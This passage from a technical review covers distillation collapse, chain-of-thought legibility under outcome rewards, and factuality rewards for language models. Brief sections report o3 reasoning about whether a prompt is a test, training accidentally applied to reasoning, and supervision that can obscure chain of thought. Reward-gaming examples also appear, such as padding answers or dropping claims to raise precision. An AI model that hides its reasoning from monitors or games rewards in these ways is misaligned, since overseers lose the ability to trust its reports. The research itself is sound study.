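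$$p\,C$$

where $p$ is the student's probability of stopping and $C$ is the divergence from the teacher it can expect after the next token, counting zero if it stops. If $p$ is 0.2 and every way of continuing leads to a further divergence of 5, then $C$ is 4 and the missing push is 0.8. It is never negative, so the usual method always favours continuing relative to the full objective. It can still raise the probability of stopping overall, and the gap shrinks as the student approaches the teacher.

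### Loops that earn high scores

A student can also fail to stop because it has started to repeat itself. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *Demystifying OPD* with two measures. The truncation rate is the share of responses that reach the length limit without a stop token. The repetition rate is based on how much zlib, a standard compression program, shrinks the last 10,000 characters of a response. Repeated text compresses well because zlib can replace each copy with a short reference to an earlier one. A response counts as repetitive if it is long enough and its ending shrinks by a factor of more than 10, compared with the usual two or three for ordinary prose. This measure catches near-exact loops but may miss responses that repeat the same point in new words.

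Luo and colleagues trained three student-teacher pairs on mathematics, again scoring every token. In all three pairs, the student improved at first. About half of the 1.5B student's training responses and 23% of the 7B students' reached the length limit during this period, and almost none were repetitive. Then, within about 30 steps, the truncation rate in all three pairs rose almost to 1 and the repetition rate to between 0.3 and 0.6, and accuracy on test problems collapsed at nearly the same time.

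The teacher's scores help explain the repetition. After a sentence has appeared several times in a row, a good predictor gives it a high probability of appearing again, even if it is useless. Both models assigned higher probabilities to repetitive text, but the teacher's increased more than the student's, so the advantage rose. Luo and colleagues found larger advantages for repeated tokens throughout training, but the effect was small while such tokens were rare.

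After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text and had four to nine times the average advantage of other tokens, so they supplied between 63% and 79% of the total advantage. If they were only 1% of the text and had four times the advantage, they would supply about 4%. Repeated tokens therefore have more influence over the next update as they become more common. The four-to-ninefold figure comes from a student that had already collapsed, so it better explains why the loops persist than why they start.

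### Remedies that worked in some runs

Luo and colleagues' remedy, Stable-OPD, adds two terms to the distillation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model in the KL term can be the student as it was at the start of training. For each problem, the student trains on four of its own responses, and the $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ term also trains it to reproduce one complete reference solution. Some of the training text therefore always ends properly, even if the student's responses do not.

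With the remedy, truncation and repetition stayed flat throughout training in one pair. In another, they rose slightly near the end, much later and much less than without it. The 7.2% average gain that Luo and colleagues report is in percentage points. It refers to the 1.5B student, whose average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 28.9% to 36.1%. The 7B student gained 3.8 points.

Most of the benefit appears to come from the reference solutions. With another teacher, the 1.5B student scored 28.0% under ordinary distillation, 29.7% with the KL term added, and 35.7% with both the KL term and the solutions. The student learns mathematics from the solutions as well as how to stop, so the gain in accuracy does not measure stability alone. Luo and colleagues did not test the solutions without the KL term.

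The KL term had a much larger effect in *SimpleOPD*, by He, Lei and colleagues (2026). Their teacher could reason for more than 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, and they trained most of their students with a limit of 32,000. Some students divided text into tokens differently from the teacher, and any token without an exact counterpart received no score, so most tokens were scored, but not all. Ordinary distillation led to long, truncated and repetitive responses. One student gave a correct answer and then repeated the same check 972 times.

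He and colleagues first masked the end-of-thinking and end-of-turn tokens out of the loss, so that the teacher could no longer penalise them directly. Truncation grew more slowly but still rose sharply later. A KL term with a coefficient of 0.5 brought truncation nearly to zero. On a benchmark of mathematical proofs, one student's score rose from 21.7 to 38.1 with the mask alone, 38.5 with the KL term alone, and 44.5 with both. The mask and the KL term, each used alone, thus produced almost the same score despite very different effects on length. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a good score does not show that training stayed stable afterwards.

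### A study in which no remedy was enough

In October 2026, Chen, Yao and Kong tried similar remedies with less success in *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*. They distilled Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 into Qwen3-1.7B, letting the teacher write one paragraph, or "bridge", in the middle of each student response. They mainly tested whether to train the student on the bridge, which made up 2.7% of the tokens. After four updates, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.5% with no loss on the bridge, and to 49.9% and 50.0% with two different kinds of loss on it.

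With longer training, the student lost the ability to stop, with or without a bridge. The student and teacher differed in when they stopped as well as how. At 47 points where the untrained student ended its response, its median probability of stopping was 0.991, while the teacher's was 0.002, counting both models' stop tokens. The teacher stopped reliably at the ends of its own answers, but those answers were much longer.

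After 16 updates, the student's probability of stopping at the same points had fallen to almost zero. The probability still fell to 0.001 when Chen and colleagues removed the final stop position from the loss. In that run, the student reached the length limit on 34 of 64 questions, compared with 3 before training and 43 when the loss included the stop position. Training on the other tokens was therefore enough to keep the student from ending many of its responses.

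They then attempted 100-step runs and abandoned any in which more than 12 of 128 test responses hit the 4,096-token limit. Each run used new student responses and left the teacher's paragraph unscored.

| Learning rate | Change | Truncated at step 25 (of 128) | At step 50 (of 128) | At step 100 (of 256) | Correct at step 100 (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 4 | 4 | 8 | 120 |
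| $10^{-6}$ | None | 31 | – | – | – |
| $10^{-6}$ | Final stop token masked | 31 | – | – | – |
| $10^{-6}$ | Masked, plus a reward for stopping | 0 | 27 | – | – |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | None | 6 | 11 | 59 | 132 |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | Final stop token masked | 9 | 14 | – | – |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | KL term, coefficient 0.5 | 6 | 13 | – | – |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | Teacher with shorter answers | 6 | 9 | 21 | 119 |

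The direct reward for stopping applied only where a response had ended. It kept the student's median probability of stopping at those points above 0.999, yet responses were again truncated. The student was still likely to stop at a proper ending, but it reached one less often. In many unfinished responses, it corrected itself endlessly without repeating exactly the same text, so a compression test could miss them.

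The KL term's failure does not contradict He and colleagues. Chen and colleagues compared the full vocabulary at each position, which made the distillation loss much larger. The KL term's gradient was only 1.4% as large as the distillation gradient at the first step, and still 13% at step 50. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore constrained the model much less in this setting, and Chen and colleagues did not try a larger one.

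Changing the teacher removed most of the additional truncation, but also the gain in accuracy. The replacement was weaker at mathematics and also wrote shorter responses, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Chen and colleagues ran each version once.

In another experiment, eight students trained for only four updates looked stable when evaluated in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounded away most of the tiny changes made by training. In 32-bit arithmetic, each student hit the length limit on 76 to 92 of 128 questions, compared with 11 to 18 in 16-bit arithmetic. The untrained student hit it on 9 questions in 32-bit arithmetic and 4 in 16-bit.

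### What this implies for choosing tokens

None of these distillation studies trained on only one or two tokens per response. But a normal response contains exactly one stop token, and the text continues until the model writes it. A selection rule that misses this token, or picks it too often, could therefore have a large effect on response length.

A rule that picks one token at random from each response would pick the stop token about once in every 4,000 responses of 4,000 tokens, or about four times in a run of 17,000 responses. Training would therefore rarely lower the probability of stopping directly, and would rarely correct a decline in it. Chen and colleagues' masked runs suggest that this probability can fall even when the stop token is left out of training, although the updates that lowered it in those runs came from thousands of other tokens.

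The lowest-score rule could select the stop token far too often. In the Qwen3 example, the stop token scored −6.7, and the lowest score in a response is typically below −16, so the rule would usually choose another token. But if the teacher gave the student's stop token a probability of $10^{-9}$, it would score −20.5, and most of the rule's updates might then train the student not to stop. Once responses began to hit the length limit, they would contain no stop token to penalise, but nothing would restore its probability either.

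The highest-score rule would rarely penalise stopping directly. It could still reward words that prolong a response, or a repeated phrase that the teacher considers much more likely than the student does. But in a long loop, both models are usually almost certain of the next token, so their probabilities differ little and the rule would probably choose a token outside the loop.

Liu, Xu and colleagues saw no collapse with one or two trained tokens, but their experiments were not a hard test of the stop-token mismatch. They paired base students with teachers trained from base models, and post-trained students with post-trained teachers, so each pair probably used the same stop token. Pairing a base student with a post-trained teacher would be a harder test. Merging the stop tokens before selection would then show how much of any change in length came from the mismatch.

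## Reasoning text when only the final answer is checked

Outcome-reward training is the most widely used method that checks only a small part of a long response. Most of the unchecked text is reasoning, or chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers. Besides growing longer, this text can become hard to read, or it can stay readable but stop affecting the answer.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language reward

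R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known early case. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model's training text, which was in several languages but mainly those two.

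The training did little to keep the model's language from changing. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the reference model could therefore change along with the model being trained.

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

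$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

If the target language is English and 100 of 2,000 words in the reasoning are Chinese, the language reward is 0.95. The trainer adds this to the reward for the answer. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so a loss of 0.05 can have a large effect even though a correct answer might earn 1. If four responses are all correct and have language rewards of 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Language consistency therefore influences training most on problems that the model always or never solves.

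This reward is calculated from every word of the reasoning, but it measures only which language the words are in, so a string of random English words would get the maximum reward.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7B model distilled from R1. The share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward and gradually fell during training without it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. This is better evidence of drift than R1-Zero's mixed languages, because the two runs differed only in the reward. The small loss in programming could mean that mixing languages helps the model reason, or just that a second reward interferes with optimizing the first. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable text. R1 still sometimes mixes languages, according to a press release from Nature Asia.

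### Garbled reasoning, and a failed replication

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models and found that R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then returned to coherent text for the final response. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was notably more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to write less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained in the same way.

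For the R1 results, Jose used 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored how illegible each piece of reasoning was.

Jose also tested whether the illegible reasoning mattered to the answer by cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and having the model answer from the part before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53%. The cut also removed any readable steps after the threshold, so the drop shows that something in the later text was useful, but not that the garbled words were. A better control would remove equally long readable passages from similar points, or replace only the garbled words and keep the rest.

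The R1 result turned out to depend on which company was running the model. R1's weights are public, so anyone can host it. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the test using Jose's code and a different host:

| Measure | Original host, Targon | New host, Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Scores of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
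| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both companies were serving the same trained model, apparently at the same reduced numerical precision, so training cannot explain the difference. The most likely cause is a fault in the original host's setup. On questions where the original host's reasoning had an average score of at least 7, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's answers to the same questions. Selecting questions by the original host's worst output probably exaggerates that gap, but the new host also did better across all 100 questions.

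In a reply to the post, Jose found the new results convincing and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the paper's evidence. Jose thought the results for Qwen models might be less sensitive to the host, but was not confident. DeepSeek's observation of mixed languages in R1-Zero does not depend on this evidence, because DeepSeek ran the model itself.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

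Fluent text can still fail to explain an answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (ICML, 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues introduced two measures of this failure and tracked them during training with an outcome reward. Their experiments directly test sparse checking.

The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is about whether the model uses what it writes. Yu and colleagues stop the reasoning after its first $k$ tokens and make the model answer immediately. They record $p_k$, the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning of $T$ tokens, and compare it with $p_T$, the probability of that answer when nothing is cut:

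$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with each probability defining a distribution over two outcomes, that answer and anything else. With natural logarithms, the CIR is 0.23 if the answer has a probability of 0.25 through the first 80% of the reasoning and 0.95 from then on. If the probability is already 0.93 before the reasoning starts and rises gradually to 0.95, the CIR is below 0.001, because the reasoning barely affected the answer.

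CIR can be low even when the reasoning was useful. In the first example, if the model reached 0.95 after a tenth of the text and spent the rest checking its work, the CIR would be 0.03.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether another model can follow the reasoning without seeing the question. Yu and colleagues delete every occurrence of the answer from the reasoning, then have GPT-4o mini predict an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The SR is 1 if the predictions match and 0 otherwise. For a puzzle about rearranging a matrix, a list of the matrices after each step would probably be sufficient, but "apply each operation in order" would not. The measure is lenient because the reasoning can leave out steps and still score 1.

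Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. In the matrix puzzles, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to general plans and partial restatements of the task. In geometry, the model wrote out slopes, equations and intersections, and both measures rose.

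Higher accuracy did not reliably mean better reasoning. Only tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points showed consistent improvement in both measures. SR fell in 63% of the other tasks. Tasks with clear and useful reasoning before training tended to keep it.

To test whether the reasoning was necessary, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models scored 5.3 points higher on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. The reasoning therefore lost its content mainly on tasks where the model didn't need it, which fits the argument that training on the answer preserves only the text that the answer depends on.

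Fine-tuning on a few good examples before reinforcement learning changed the result. For eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini explain solutions as if to a student. They fine-tuned their own model on the explanations, without the final answers, and then trained it with the outcome reward as before.

| Example explanations | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
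|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Both measures kept rising during reinforcement learning, although the reward checked only the answer. An outcome reward can therefore preserve or improve informative reasoning if the model already tends to write it.

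The other remedy adds SR or CIR to the reward with a weight of 1. Each addition generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that deletes restatements of the question. Scores on that version rose too. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks the model almost never solved, because it contains no information about how to solve them. It also scores the reasoning itself, so the supervision is no longer sparse in the same way.

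These were small models working on puzzles. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examines 16 frontier models and reports what share of their written steps were necessary for the answer. The share was below 18% for general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and Qwen3.5, but 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on grade-school mathematics. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning depended on their steps more than the general-purpose models, so such training does not always make the written reasoning irrelevant to the answer. The main tasks were classifying sentiment and solving grade-school problems, which strong models can often do without written steps. Models could depend on their steps much more when problems are harder.

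Readable text also doesn't reliably show which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the wording was a reasonable guide to the consequential steps in wrong responses, but hardly any guide in correct ones. Text that a person can read easily may also be less useful to another model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped weaker models less.

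### Does garbled text do useful work?

Researchers disagree about why reasoning text becomes strange. Some think the strange text helps the model. If they are right, training the model to write normally could reduce its accuracy, and a reader who skips the strange passages could miss part of the solution.

The 53% drop is the most direct evidence for this view, despite the problem with what the cut removed. Jose's finding that reasoning was less legible on harder questions also fits, but harder questions usually need longer responses, which give a faulty host more chances to produce nonsense.

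Jose also argued that the comparison between hosts does not settle whether garbled reasoning is useful. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly when its reasoning stops early, 35% when it continues in garbled text, and 45% when it continues in plain English. Garbled text would then be better than stopping early but worse than plain English. The new R1 results address only the comparison with plain English, as nostalgebraist accepted. In another test, Jose generated 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. Legible reasoning did better on some questions and illegible reasoning on others.

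OpenAI's o3 provides better examples of strange but useful reasoning text, in which some ordinary words take on unusual meanings. In published excerpts, it mentions "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, while working out whether a prompt is a test. The passage would confuse a reader who doesn't know the name, but deleting the word would remove information the model may be using.

### A habit that nothing discourages

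An alternative explanation is that the odd text does nothing and persists because the reward never penalises it and training reinforces it along with the successful responses that contain it. Researchers at Meta observed that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes less common early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later once some successful responses contain it. They saw this especially in agents trained for software engineering.

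Some of o3's text is very hard to explain as useful work. When asked to interpret a string of its own peculiar vocabulary, the model repeated one 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, and it is difficult to see what the later repetitions could add. The model also treated the words as an unfamiliar puzzle, but this is weaker evidence because a model might use a word productively without being able to explain it.

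Models more capable than o3 also write English that is much more ordinary, so strong reasoning does not require strange text. But like the comparison between R1's hosts, this one does not show whether o3 would get worse if someone removed its strange text.

The matrix puzzles support the general idea more clearly, since the reasoning became vague without the score dropping. Garbled words might spread in the same way, but Yu and colleagues measured only whether the reasoning was useful and sufficient, not whether it was fluent.

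### Readers and other stages of training

Reasoning text may also seem strange partly because of who or what is reading it. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge. Its author found that illegibility scores varied between judges and could be affected by Chinese words even when the words made sense in context. Jose heard a similar criticism, that GPT-4o had given illegibility scores that were too high to some reasoning that was difficult but readable.

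Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in 2026, were in non-Latin scripts. That is about 34 times the share for GPT-5, which was 0.016%. Many of the foreign words fitted the meaning of the English sentences around them, so a reader who knew both languages could follow. But they were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so a count of foreign words includes both harmless substitutions and signs of degraded reasoning.

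Some odd text may imitate human notes. On long puzzles about the order of events, DeepSeek V3.2 begins with fairly complete sentences and gradually drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names. In one passage, the abbreviated version took 92 tokens and the same text with full words took 89, which is evidence against the idea that the model developed a private language to save tokens because its training penalised length. The model's occasional Chinese can also contain a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a common slip when people type Chinese phonetically. Such mistakes are easier to explain if the model is copying rough notes from its pretraining data than if it invented an efficient code.

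Other strange text may come from a later stage of training. OpenAI released a few excerpts of reasoning from a version of o3 that had been through reinforcement learning for capabilities but not safety training. Long repetitions of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" were much rarer in these excerpts than in the finished model's reasoning. This suggests that most of the repetition came from safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Some words already had unusual meanings in the excerpts, so reinforcement learning may have produced those meanings.

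### The contrast with Claude

Claude's reasoning may be legible because outcome training leaves text readable when a model starts from good examples. Yu and colleagues' results with a few explanations make this plausible. Anthropic may also have trained the reasoning itself, intentionally or not.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

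The 8% error cannot explain the contrast that Jose reported in 2025, because all three affected models came out later. Earlier exposure of reasoning to graders might explain some of it. But we can't tell from exposure alone what the reward favoured, because a grader that sees the reasoning may reward clear text, penalise admissions of bad behaviour, or largely ignore the reasoning and score the result.

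Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that indirect pressure matters more than these accidents. Claude does not sharply separate its reasoning from its output and sometimes reasons in the output itself, so training the output to be clear and acceptable could also change the reasoning. Greenblatt's guess is mainly about how much of its reasoning Claude writes down, but the same pressure could affect its readability. Claude's reasoning might then be easier to read but less complete.

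OpenAI's models are not a clean comparison either. Graders had access to the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The two companies also use different base models, starting examples and safety training, any of which could affect legibility.

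A fair test would train two copies of one model with the same outcome reward and show the grader the reasoning in only one run. The grader could still influence the reasoning in the other run, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that supervising outputs alone can alter the reasoning that precedes them.

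## Long answers when only factual claims are checked

In a long factual answer, parts of the answer can go unchecked, as well as the reasoning before it. When developers reward a model for the accuracy of its claims, the share of tokens that gets checked is probably much higher than in mathematics, since a dense biography may contain a checkable claim in almost every sentence.

### From claims to a reward

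VeriScore, a widely used claim-checking pipeline, has a language model split the answer into claims that make sense on their own, then judge each one against documents from a search engine. The simplest reward is precision, the share of claims that the documents support.

The pipeline would probably extract the date and the almshouse from the sentence "More importantly, Bellevue Hospital opened in 1736 as an almshouse, which explains its long concern for the poor." It would not check "More importantly", and it may not check whether the hospital's origin explains its concern for the poor. No verdict depends on where the sentence appears in the answer or on what the answer leaves out. Some graders explicitly exempt certain sentences. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) told their judge model to pass any sentence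 that needs no factual support, such as an opinion, a greeting or a disclaimer.

An answer with 16 true claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.80, while one with 3 out of 3 has a precision of 1.00. A reward for precision therefore favours the second answer, even though it has 13 fewer true claims. The model can raise its precision by dropping the claims it is least sure of, including many that are true, even when the longer answer would fit easily within the length limit.

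### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the figures here come from its July 2026 version. If an answer has $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The middle term rewards detail. $W$ measures relevance and general quality. It is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the first term's denominator avoids division by zero and slightly favours longer answers. The first term is 0.76 for the answer with 16 true claims out of 20 and 0.75 for the one with 3 out of 3. An answer with 5 out of 5 still scores higher than both, at 0.83.

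Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with GRPO and tested on six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
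| Precision and relevance, μ = 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

When trained for precision alone, the model made more supported claims than before, rather than taking the expected shortcut of saying less. Its win rate fell, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute to facts less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term raised both factual measures but lowered the win rate further, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

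The relevance term corrected this with little loss of precision. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison counts about as much as two more supported claims in a 20-claim answer. The paper's main model uses this version with the weight on detail set to zero, so its headline results, 23.1 points more precision and 23% more supported claims, come from two of the three terms.

Controlling length would not have been enough. The researchers also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within 10% of each other in length. It made slightly more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

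These win rates reflect one model's overall preference, which no human readers confirmed. An overall preference cannot show whether the explanations became clearer or the order more sensible. The main model's win rate also varied from 65.2% on one set of questions to 47.1% on another.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Wang, Yang and colleagues gave a factual reward of 1 if the sources supported every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise, which makes longer answers riskier. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, expected precision is 0.90 at any length, but the chance of earning the reward falls from 73% with 3 claims to 12% with 20.

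They subtracted up to 0.2 for low information density and up to another 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text. In this example, the density penalty is too small to offset the risk of making more claims. A bare answer with 3 claims would have an expected reward of 0.53 even after the full density penalty, compared with 0.12 for a detailed answer with 20 claims.

Answers did become much shorter in claims. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were supported shows what the training removed from Qwen3-4B's answers:

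| Test | Supported claims, before and after | Unsupported claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (general topics) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a given document) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where most of the model's claims were wrong before training, the reward removed errors without reducing the number of supported claims on average. On the other two tests, where the model was mostly right before training, the reward removed about three supported claims for every unsupported one. The averages include refusals, which contain no claims and count as correct answers. The trained model refused about 30% of the biography questions.

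Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a more lenient version. Their verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 unless it finds a contradiction, so claims the documents don't mention pass, as does "I don't know". On biographies, training reduced Qwen3-8B's claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6 and its correct claims from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the original claims were again wrong, which made it easier to cut claims without losing correct ones.

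Chen, Asai and colleagues also measured general usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests. The score stayed almost level, at 54.7 before training and 53.9 after, although the answers were shorter. Training with a reward based on VeriScore instead lowered the score to 42.2, and that model wrote more superficial text in the examples they examined. The stable score also depended on limits outside the factual reward. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. The researchers also planned to stop any run that lost more than 10% on a general benchmark. That rule cannot explain the whole difference between the two models' scores, since the reported VeriScore model had lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

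Most of these rewards ignore the reasoning before the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues also checked the reasoning by extracting claims from the whole chain of thought. This helped when the model had a document to work from but hurt on LongFact, possibly because the judge treated tentative ideas as finished claims. They settled on having the model summarise its reasoning and the judge check the summary.

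### Rewarding coverage of known facts

A reward can also check the answer against a list of facts it ought to contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built such lists from the model's own knowledge. They sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the important supported ones, about ten per question. During training, one score measures how many of the listed facts the new answer includes, and another measures how often it gets them right when it mentions them. A separate model estimates whether each claim in the answer is true, without needing a search engine.

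Their best version gives these scores weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the 20-claim answer includes nine of ten listed facts, contradicts none, and has an average truth score of 0.80. It scores 0.225 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.875 overall. An answer with three true claims, all on the list, scores 0.075 + 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.825. The longer answer scores higher here, but it would score lower if it included only six of the listed facts.

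Responses from a 14B model grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training. On LongFact, precision rose from 68.5% to 70.4%, and a judge preferred the trained model's answers 94.6% of the time. When the truth score was the only factual reward, precision reached 79.3%, but the judge preferred the model's answers 36.8% of the time. On a second test, LongWiki, using only the truth score lowered recall, a capped count of supported claims, from 0.661 to 0.369.

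The high win rates are weak evidence about the quality of the prose, because the judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, and the opponent was a base model whose responses were short. On one difficult test, training only on the listed facts lowered precision but still produced a win rate of 81.5%, so the judge may have given more weight to coverage than to accuracy.

In one published example, an answer about the lawyer Amal Clooney became several times longer after training. The new answer corrected errors about her education, but it also added sections of general praise, including the sentence "Her work continues to inspire and influence legal practitioners". The claim extractor is supposed to skip such opinions, so they should not affect the truth score.

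When Li, Wang and colleagues started training from a base model, its reasoning got shorter while its answers got longer. This did not happen when they started from a model already fine-tuned to reason, so the factual reward alone does not determine how much unchecked reasoning a model writes.

### Training on rewritten answers

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer using facts from the reliable steps only, with instructions to keep the text coherent and preserve its order. The model learned to reproduce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, instead of being trained with a claim-based reward. For smaller models, the researchers added on-policy distillation from a larger one.

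Every token of the rewritten answer is a training target, so this setting is related to sparse supervision but isn't a case of it. The trained model has examples of transitions and explanations to imitate, even if nobody checked whether they were true. Sentences with no factual content could stay in the rewritten answer to preserve its structure.

Answers became 56% to 63% shorter across three Qwen3 models, while the reasoning shrank by at most 13%. For Qwen3-8B without the added distillation, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8% and the paper's helpfulness score fell from 79.4 to 73.1. This score counts supported claims relative to a typical answer, up to a cap, so an answer could lose all its explanation without scoring lower. The score fell for the Qwen3 models and rose for the two Llama models.

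Luo, Peng and colleagues assessed fluency and coherence directly on a set of open-ended chat questions, and their models won most of the comparisons. This is better evidence about the rest of the text than a count of claims, but the method they tested gave the model complete, fluent answers to copy.

Their comparisons also raise doubts about how general the earlier gains are. When they trained Qwen3-8B, precision ended at 60.3% with a VeriScore reward and 62.7% with the contradiction check, barely above where it started. Differences in training data and test questions may explain some of the gap between these results and the original papers'.

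### Detectors that flag names and dates

Searching for evidence is slow, so some researchers read the model's internal activity instead. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate whether each token belongs to an invented entity such as a name, date or citation. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the entities in the training texts using web search.

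Every token inside an entity gets that entity's label, which is 1 if the entity is invented and 0 if it is supported. All other tokens, called background tokens, also get 0, but only because they are outside any marked entity. Nobody has verified them, so a muddled explanation gets the same label as a clear one.

Background tokens far outnumber entity tokens, so the researchers gave each entity token ten times the weight of a background token. In a 400-token answer with 40 entity tokens, the entity tokens would carry 53% of the weight in this part of the loss. Later in training, the loss shifts towards the highest-scoring token in each entity, since an error in "born in 2002" may be only in the last digits.

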